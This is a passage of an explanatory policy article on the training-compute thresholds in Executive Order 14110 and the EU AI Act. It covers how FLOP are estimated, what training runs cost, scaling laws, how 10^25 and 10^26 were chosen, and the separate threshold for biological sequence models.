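# Setting training-compute thresholds to catch the next generation of frontier AI models

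## What is training compute, and why would a law count it?

A training-compute threshold is a legal cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations used to create an AI model. Developers who exceed it take on extra duties, such as notifying a government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first such threshold, at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). President Trump revoked the order on entering office, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*. The European Union's AI Act, which Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10^25. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can handle many kinds of task) above this threshold poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of harm to society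 at large.

Both numbers were near or above the compute used in the largest training runs at the time. Lawmakers wanted to cover the next generation of models without burdening everyone who trains a small one, so they needed a quantity that someone could know before the model existed.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and the stages of training

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which software adjusts during training until the model predicts its data well. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is a single step, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training.

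FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a chip's speed. If total compute is the distance a car has travelled, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Engineers' notation blurs the two. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on a family of language models, uses "FLOPs" for a training total and "TFLOPs" for the speed of a chip. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in that week would take about 53,000 A100s.

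Numbers this large are expressed in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European threshold of 10^25, although the exponents differ by only one.

Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text, from an enormous body of text. Llama 3's tokens average just under four characters of English. In post-training, the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding and reasoning. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and it uses compute separately from training. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning, the main form of post-training, usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training. That share has since grown, and people disagree about which activities a legal count should include.

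### Two ways to estimate the total

Nobody tallies the operations one by one. Developers estimate them, either from the design of the model or from the machines that trained it.

The design method needs two facts, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D):

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model passes the token through its parameters, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so for these N counts only the active ones. The formula is old for the field but still current, and *UberWeb* (2026),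 a paper on multilingual training data, calls it the standard approximation.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's report, makes a good example because Meta published both facts. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure Meta reports. The formula leaves out some work, mainly the part of the calculation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, compared the short formula with a detailed count for this model. The detailed count was 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

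The hardware method starts from the other end:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the training run achieves. It never gets near 100%, because chips sit idle while data moves through memory and earlier calculations finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60%. Meta used up to 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and each performed about 400 trillion operations per second during the main stage, or 41% of its peak. Together the chips performed roughly 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 67 days, which is plausible because large training runs usually last two to four months.

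An estimate made with the hardware method will be wrong if it uses the chip's peak speed for the wrong number format. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for the less precise 8-bit ones, so confusing the two throws the estimate off by a factor of two. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. It accepts either method and asks that the result be accurate to within 30% of the figure reported. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith could therefore have a true total of 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

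Across 23 models for which both methods of estimating training compute were possible, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable here because the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so a factor of 1.4 amounts to about three months of growth.

### Where real models fall

Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It also took far more than 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video. But it took well under 10^26 FLOP, so the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110 for models above that threshold would not have applied.

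The table compares it with some smaller models. The figures for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and those for the other small models come from *UberWeb*.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest line passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 3B | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^22 | none |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
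| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |

Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but it took more than five times as much compute to train because its developers used 120 times as much text. A law that counted parameters would wrongly rank GPT-3 higher.

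The largest model in the table is no longer near the frontier, the group of most capable models at a given time. According to Epoch AI's page *Llama 3.1-405B*, the model ranked third of 67 in Epoch's index of model capability when Meta released it in July 2024. By mid-2026 it had dropped to 162nd of 240, although its training compute had not changed.

### What the thresholds cost

The H100 is a convenient chip for estimating the cost of compute. Suppose a developer achieves 40% utilisation, close to what Meta managed, and rents each chip for an assumed round figure of $2 an hour. In one hour, each chip performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

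| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 70,000 | $140,000 |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 27 million | $53 million |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million |

These figures depend a good deal on utilisation. At 20% utilisation, the cost of 10^25 FLOP doubles to $28 million, and at 60% it falls to about $9 million.

Heim and Koessler published a conversion that comes to half as much, at $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour and called it "rather optimistic", but the price explains only about a tenth of the gap. At that price, $7 million buys 3.9 million hours, so each chip must sustain about 710 trillion operations per second to reach 10^25. That is 72% of the H100's 16-bit peak, well above anything Meta reported, but a more believable 36%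 of its 8-bit peak. Their figure therefore suits a developer who trains in the coarser 8-bit format and is probably too low for anyone else.

Both conversions include only the cost of renting chips for the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments. As a rough guide, almost no university laboratory could afford a 10^25 run, but a well-funded start-up could. A 10^26 run needs a budget of around $100 million or more.

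Time is less of an obstacle than money. Erben and colleagues note that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a cluster of 100,000 H100s in July 2024. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

### Scaling laws

Legislators have reason to count training compute because it affects what a model can do. The evidence comes from scaling laws, patterns that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and plotting the results. The standard measure is loss, the amount of error in a model's predictions. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more compute, increasing parameters and data together. Because the curve is so regular, a developer can train small models cheaply and use the results to forecast how a much larger one will perform. Developers can also use scaling laws to decide how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more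 text. But scaling laws are based on past models, and the pattern is not guaranteed to continue.

Meta's engineers used scaling laws to plan Llama 3.1 405B. They trained small models on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, found the best model size at each budget, and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what they then built. They also attempted the harder task of forecasting the big model's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of reasoning. They predicted the model's loss on the test questions from compute, then predicted the share of correct answers from that loss, using data from older, larger Llama 2 models as well for the second step. The forecast slightly underestimated the real score. So, for at least one test, a developer knew before training roughly how well a model would perform with thousands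 of times more compute than its small experimental models.

### The case for compute as an initial filter

Heim and Koessler divide the regulator's problem into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what to measure, where to set the threshold, and what to require of models above it. They propose measuring training compute and give six reasons.

The most important reason for a law to count training compute is its link to risk, which scaling laws support. More compute tends to mean lower loss, and lower loss tends to mean more capability. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures can do more harm.

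A developer planning to spend tens of millions of dollars on training also works out in advance how much compute it will need, so it can tell a regulator before training starts and tighten security before there is a model to steal. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. The obvious alternatives, a model's abilities and its number of users, come too late for this purpose, since nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before release.

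Training compute is easy to estimate, because developers only have to multiply a few figures they already have. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists, but the gap between the two estimates is modest, so this seems inconvenient rather than disqualifying.

A compute threshold is also harder to evade than one based on test scores. A company can tune a model to score badly on a particular test and lose little by it. If it cuts training compute while using the same methods, it gets a weaker model, which is what the regulator would have wanted anyway. The exception is progress in training methods, which steadily lowers the compute needed for a given ability.

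Outsiders can, in principle, check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long without learning anything about the model's design or data. I find this the least convincing reason to count compute, because not every developer rents. Meta trained Llama 3 on its own clusters, where no outside company records usage.

Erben and colleagues add that access to cloud companies' records might need new legislation, and they expect thorough verification to be difficult without it.

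Finally, training with more compute costs more money, so a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 automatically spares academics and small firms, which cannot afford to cross it. The duties fall on companies that can pay for compliance. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover developers with less money.

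From these features they conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter" that separates the few models that deserve a closer look from the great majority that almost certainly do not. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in depth. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, though it does not assume that a platform becomes dangerous at exactly that number.

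### A crude proxy

The filter needs a second stage because each step connecting compute to risk is weak. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but abilities can improve in sudden jumps. OpenAI's early GPT-3 models scored close to zero at arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps are products of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Heim and Koessler respond that all-or-nothing results are often the ones people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones.

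Erben and colleagues report that compute weakly predicts average performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is awkward for a safety law because the abilities that worry governments, such as help with building a biological weapon, are fairly specific. The researchers also judge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers have changed how they build models. They still consider compute the best measure available before deployment.

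Risk depends on a model's ability, but also on how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. A FLOP count doesn't measure these other factors. Some harms also have little to do with scale, since even a small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright. Heim and Koessler would leave such problems to rules that apply regardless of compute.

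They recommend matching the severity of the duty to the quality of the measure. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The safeguards it must adopt should then depend on the test results. They allow a few precautions to be required from the start, such as protecting the model against theft, provided the developer can drop any that prove unnecessary.

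They add that, other things being equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold. The two pioneering laws did the reverse. Executive Order 14110 mostly required companies to report to the government, and it set its threshold at 10^26. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, but its threshold is ten times lower.

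## Why did the United States choose 10^26 and the European Union 10^25?

The thresholds differ partly because the two governments had different powers. President Biden acted without Congress, under a Cold War statute that let him demand information from companies but gave him only a weak basis for stricter rules. The European Union was writing a full statute and could impose heavier duties. American officials also wanted a threshold that no existing model had reached, while the European Commission wanted one that covered the best models of the day.

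### The American trigger

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models" (section 4.2(a); Federal Register, 2023). The order defined such a model as one that learns from broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

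Companies had to report three things:

1. Their current and planned training activities, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers.
2. Who owned and possessed the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company guarded them.
3. The results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response.

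The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: helping non-state groups get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Nobody could apply the definition of a dual-use foundation model with much confidence before training, because it depends partly on what the finished model can do. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said at the time that experts did not know how to identify the models dangerous enough to qualify. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to write and regularly update a set of "technical conditions" for deciding which models were covered, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of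 National Intelligence. Until those conditions existed, the duties applied to any model above an interim threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations used in training. Biological models had a lower threshold, and computing clusters had a separate one.

Because the order also counted integer operations, a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The order used 10^26 again in Section 4.2(c), which directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could be used for malicious hacking. This threshold was also provisional, and it applied only to training on a very large cluster.

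Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. In the *Time* article *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, called the use of the Act to require disclosure "very aggressive" and open to legal challenge. He thought the government would have an even weaker legal case if it tried to act against a developer whose model was unsafe. Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found it "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed the tests.

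Blanchard nevertheless doubted that anyone would sue, because almost all the companies likely to be affected were already working with the government voluntarily. The high threshold helped keep a lawsuit unlikely, since a threshold low enough to cover dozens of smaller developers as well would have given more companies a reason to sue. This is an inference from Blanchard's remark, and he did not give it as the reason for the number.

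### What officials said about 10^26

Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The closest thing to an official explanation comes from a virtual briefing that the administration held before releasing the order. Scharre, who attended, told Henshall that an official said the aim was for current models to fall below the threshold, but that the next generation of state-of-the-art models probably would not. This explanation is second-hand and the official is unnamed, but it fits the figures.

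GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship, was then the most capable model available to the public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI had used about a fifth of the threshold to train it, or roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the fourfold annual growth mentioned earlier, training compute doubles every six months, so a fivefold increase takes about 2.3 doublings, or 14 months:

log₂(5) × 6 months ≈ 14 months

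OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If GPT-4 was typical of the trend, the first model above 10^26 would have appeared around May 2024, about seven months after Biden signed the order. This estimate is rough, and according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model of that size as of July 2024. But it shows that 10^26 was a near-term target. Scientific American likewise wrote that the rule would probably apply to the next version of GPT.

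### The European trigger

Under Article 51(1) of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this comparison is difficult to make, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

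The developer must then notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

The developer of a model above 10^25 can rebut this presumption under Article 52(2), but it must show that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. For a model below the threshold, the burden is on the Commission, which can still classify the model as posing systemic risk by weighing criteria in an annex to the Act. These include, as Heim and Koessler note, the model's size, the quantity and quality of its training data, and its number of users.

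Section 4.2 of the American order gave developers above the threshold no comparable way to be exempted. An exemption mattered less there because a wrongly classified developer would at worst face some unnecessary paperwork, whereas under the AI Act it could face a continuing programme of testing and risk reduction.

### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The AI Act was already well advanced when generative AI took off and forced lawmakers to reconsider what obligations to place on developers of the underlying models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the final deal, calls these obligations one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics in the negotiations.

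Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, and favoured tiers, with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy opposed this. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), they were under pressure from their own AI companies and wanted self-regulation through a code of conduct. *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a stronger position, in which France and Germany opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI because it would put their developers at a competitive disadvantage. The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules as a whole.

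In the last stage of negotiations, the Council of the EU (2023) listed foundation models among twelve topics for the fifth trilogue, the closed-door bargaining between Parliament, Council and Commission. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*, member states' ambassadors were due to discuss them on 1 December, before the trilogue on 6 December. The 10^25 threshold was public by 7 December. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv, which had seen a compromise document. The document automatically classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as "systemic" and let the new AI Office designate others using a list of criteria. The negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December.

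The governments were arguing over whether to regulate these models at all, and the figure itself seems to have received little public debate. The Commission explained it only briefly. According to the news report *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission suggested that the figure was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models. It also claimed that lawmakers had not considered whether the threshold would apply to GPT-4 or Google's Gemini during the trilogue, and that developers would have to work this out for themselves.

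These two claims are hard to reconcile, because anyone who wants to capture the current frontier needs some idea of which models are on it. Perhaps the officials who picked the number had particular models in mind but the politicians who approved it did not, or perhaps the Commission preferred not to name companies.

In a statement dated 9 December, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) counted GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and "perhaps one or two other models" above the 10^25 threshold. He approved of the duties but thought the threshold was too high. Both models he named are American, which may have made the threshold easier for Paris and Berlin to accept. This is a guess about motives, and the Commission's stated aim does not depend on it.

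### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler use mid-2024 figures to divide models into three groups by their distance from the frontier, which helps in comparing the two thresholds.

| Position of the models | Training compute (FLOP) | Reason to cover them | Threshold that starts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | They may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before | Executive Order 14110 |
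| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | They may already show warning signs, and governments may want to check developers' claims | EU AI Act |
| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | Their abilities are not fully known, so covering them leaves a margin of safety | neither |

The European threshold of 10^25 covers models at the frontier and everything above it, so the European law also covers every model that the American order was designed to catch. GPT-4's training compute, about 2 × 10^25, was twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

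A threshold above the frontier focuses regulation on the few models most likely to be risky, but it may miss a dangerous model that already exists. A threshold below the frontier is the least likely to miss a dangerous model, but it is also the most likely to burden developers whose models turn out to be harmless. It also creates a lot of work for the regulator, which has to check every report it receives.

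The European definition left lawmakers little room to set a higher threshold. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so at least one model always meets the definition. If the threshold had been 10^26 in December 2023, the presumption would have applied to no model. Heim and Koessler read the definition as referring to a group of models that changes over time, which would mean the threshold has to change too.

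The EU's threshold had far more time than the American one to become outdated before it took effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, about 20 months after the political agreement, whereas the American order required reports within 90 days. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would have become ten times larger in those 20 months, and a threshold set at the frontier when negotiators agreed on it would then have been well below the frontier.

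Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should judge the finished product after post-training, such as ChatGPT, rather than the raw pre-trained model. On this view, a regulator should have chosen 10^26 in mid-2024 only if it believed that no existing model had worrying abilities, even after fine-tuning and other improvements. A regulator that chose 10^25 should have concluded that products built on models like GPT-4 already needed regulation.

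Post-training methods also improve after a model is finished. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. They suggest that regulators could lower the threshold by "an order of magnitude or so" to allow for future improvements. A tenfold reduction would bring the American threshold down to the European one. A government that agreed with the United States about the dangers of existing models could therefore still have chosen 10^25 because it was more cautious about how much developers might later improve them.

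### Reasons for aiming above existing models

The official at the briefing explained which models the administration wanted to catch, but other people have made most of the arguments for leaving existing models alone and focusing on their successors.

The most persuasive of these is that new abilities are hard to predict. By October 2023 the public had been using GPT-4 for seven months, and researchers had some idea of what it could and could not do. Nobody had that experience with a model trained on five times as much compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that GPT-4 could not design a biological weapon but a later model might. The most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and the leading companies were planning to use more, so a dangerous ability would probably appear first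 in a model trained with more compute than any before it. The article proposed testing for dangerous abilities in every model above a threshold set between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5, which is roughly where Biden's threshold was. The argument assumes that more compute remains the main route to new abilities, and it is a better reason to test new models than to ignore old ones.

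A high threshold also affects few companies. In September 2024 the Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", and that small organisations do not usually have the vast computing power needed to reach it. The department was certifying, as American law requires, that its proposed rule would not significantly harm small businesses. Its statement is good evidence of the threshold's effect, but weaker evidence of why the White House had chosen it eleven months earlier.

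Some commentators welcomed the number for the same reason. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a collection of early responses, that he expected many people to object that governments should regulate only the uses of AI. In his view, a compute threshold was itself the "light-touch approach" because it affected only the few laboratories trying to build human-level or superhuman AI.

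Setting the threshold above existing models also gives regulators time. They can draft their questions and hire staff before the first difficult case arrives, and no company has to change a product it already sells. The order gave regulators more time by asking about planned training as well as completed models. Heim and Koessler mention the related benefit of learning early what developers are about to build. A commenter on *On the Executive Order*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that the threshold was a precursor to stricter rules, since it is easier to set a limit early and keep it. No official confirmed this, and the order ended before anyone could find out.

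### Objections

If no model crosses the threshold, the government learns nothing from it about the models people are using. The 10^26 threshold did not require OpenAI to report on GPT-4 in late 2023, whatever harm the model could do. Hacker's complaint that even 10^25 was too high applies more strongly to the American threshold, which is ten times higher. Defenders of the threshold can reply that a reporting rule for future models does not prevent other rules for existing ones. The order's reporting rule also covered plans, so companies could have something to report before any model crossed the threshold.

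*The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the Canadian AI company Cohere, disputes the link between compute and risk. It adds to the weaknesses that Heim and Koessler concede, arguing that a FLOP count ignores the quality of a model's data and the work done to make the model safe. Cohere has an interest in the outcome because it develops models. The paper also notes that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds then in place, but this is a weaker criticism because officials intended existing models to fall below the American threshold.

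Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall he worried that a threshold rewards companies for getting the same performance out of slightly less compute, especially if they fear that reporting would expose trade secrets. In late 2023, a developer could have trained a model with four times the compute used for GPT-4 without having to report it to the government.

Other critics opposed the order as a whole. *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, an essay in the newsletter Hardcore Software, called it premature and "a clear case of regulatory capture", meaning that established companies had bent the rules in their own favour. The threshold is a poor example of regulatory capture, because it placed the reporting duties on the largest developers and exempted their smaller rivals, at least until those rivals grew.

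The objection that the thresholds are arbitrary is harder to dismiss. LawAI, a legal think tank, responded to it in comments on a draft report about frontier AI policy in California. It argued that setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is also somewhat arbitrary, because most characteristics vary continuously and nothing special happens at the chosen point. Governments set such limits anyway because the alternative is to regulate everyone or nobody.

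This justifies having a threshold, but it does little to justify the choice between 10^25 and 10^26, which is closer to choosing between 65 and 650. At the rough costs given earlier, that choice decides whether the duties begin at a training run of about $14 million or one of about $140 million. Both governments picked a power of ten, and neither published a calculation linking its number to a level of danger. They could defend the number's position relative to existing models, but that position changes every few months. LawAI similarly argues in another commentary that any threshold will turn out to include models that need no attention, miss some that do, or both, so the law needs a way to update it.

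### What the order achieved

The Commerce Department began collecting reports on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. It sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government learned from them.

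The department then tried to turn the survey into a permanent system. On 11 September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The legal authority came from a defence statute, so the bureau had to justify the rule on defence grounds. It said manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know how many companies were building powerful models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and how well the companies protected them from attack. The bureau also wanted warning of abilities that enemies could exploit. None of these reasons explains why reporting should start at 10^26.

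The bureau nevertheless proposed to keep the number and asked the public to comment on it. The new text made the trigger more precise by applying it to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, whereas the order had referred to any model trained with that much compute. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which is the usual industry practice. Otherwise, a company could have halved its total by counting the pair as one.

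The Federal Register notice sets out how reporting would have worked:

- Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau by email if it had carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. The same applied to acquiring a large enough cluster.
- The bureau would reply with detailed questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
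- If the bureau found an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. Further questions to clarify an answer would carry a seven-day deadline.
- A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The range was wide even though the department had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. The bureau expected the number to rise as the technology spread, though it noted that raising the thresholds could limit the increase. It put the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, this is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work, which is a trivial cost for a company spending more than $100 million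 on a single training run.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Because the White House had created the 10^26 trigger without a vote in Congress, the next president could remove it without one. Toner had seen this weakness at the start, when she told Henshall that the order was "putting the ball in Congress's court". The European threshold is part of a statute, so no single official can revoke it.

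Trump's order of 2 June 2026 singles out models by their skill at cyber operations instead of by their training compute. It gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring that skill, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The agencies also decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that such a benchmark is a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, although Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing. A benchmark measures the ability that worries the government more directly than a compute count can. But the agencies need a working model to test, whereas Biden's order asked companies about models they had not yet trained.

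## Why did Executive Order 14110 set separate triggers for biological models and computing clusters?

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 set two triggers besides the general threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies had to report any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. Anyone who possessed a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report it, whether or not they had trained a model on it. The text in the Federal Register gives no reason for either number. The most likely explanation is that biological models use too little compute to ever reach the general threshold, and that cluster reports show who could train the next generation of models before anyone does.

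### What biological models learn

DNA is a long string of four chemical letters, called nucleotides. Cells translate parts of it into proteins, which are chains of twenty kinds of amino acid. Biologists write both as text, so developers can train models on them much as they train language models. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, learns by predicting the next nucleotide. Many protein models instead learn to fill in amino acids hidden during training.

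Such a model can learn some biology without being told what any gene does, because evolution has weeded out many sequences that do not work. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues changed single letters near the start of thousands of genes and measured how far the model's probability for each sequence fell. The probability fell sharply when they changed the three letters that mark where a gene begins. Further along, the effect rose and fell every three letters, which matches the way cells read DNA.

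These models can also generate new sequences. *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's announcement of its protein model, describes an attempt to design a new fluorescent protein. The company tested 96 of the model's suggestions in the laboratory. Several glowed, including one unlike any natural protein, though it was 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins. Starting from that protein, the model generated another 96 candidates. One was about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins and shared only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative.

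A model that can design a useful protein might also help someone design a harmful one, and the order listed biological weapons first among the dangers for red-team tests. But in 2023 the largest biological model had used about a thirtieth of GPT-4's training compute. Even if compute for such models had grown nearly fourfold a year, the largest would have needed about four years to reach 10^26 operations.

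### A threshold that one model had already crossed

That largest model was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts its training compute at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the biological threshold. The design method gives the same answer for its 100 billion parameters and trillion training tokens. Its developers used 768 A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023. At full speed those chips could have performed 3.4 × 10^24 operations, so the estimate implies utilisation of about 18%, a little below the usual range. Epoch AI also found more than a dozen biological models within a factor of ten of the threshold.

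Two larger models followed. EvolutionaryScale reports more than 10^24 FLOP for ESM3 and believed this to be the most compute anyone had used to train a biological model. The larger version of Evo 2, released in 2025 after the order's revocation, took about 2.2 × 10^24 by the design method:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The table also includes some smaller models. The size of the original Evo comes from *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*, and the figures for HyPLM-Flash and E1-600M, two protein models, come from the *HyPLM Technical Report* (2026). The totals for the three Evo models are approximate because researchers developed the formula for language models with a different design.

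| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPLM-Flash | 0.6 billion | 726 billion | 2.8 × 10^21 | 0.03 |
| Evo | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| E1-600M | 0.6 billion | 4 trillion | 1.5 × 10^22 | 0.15 |
| Evo 2 (small) | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
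| ESM3 | 98 billion | not stated | over 10^24 | over 10 |
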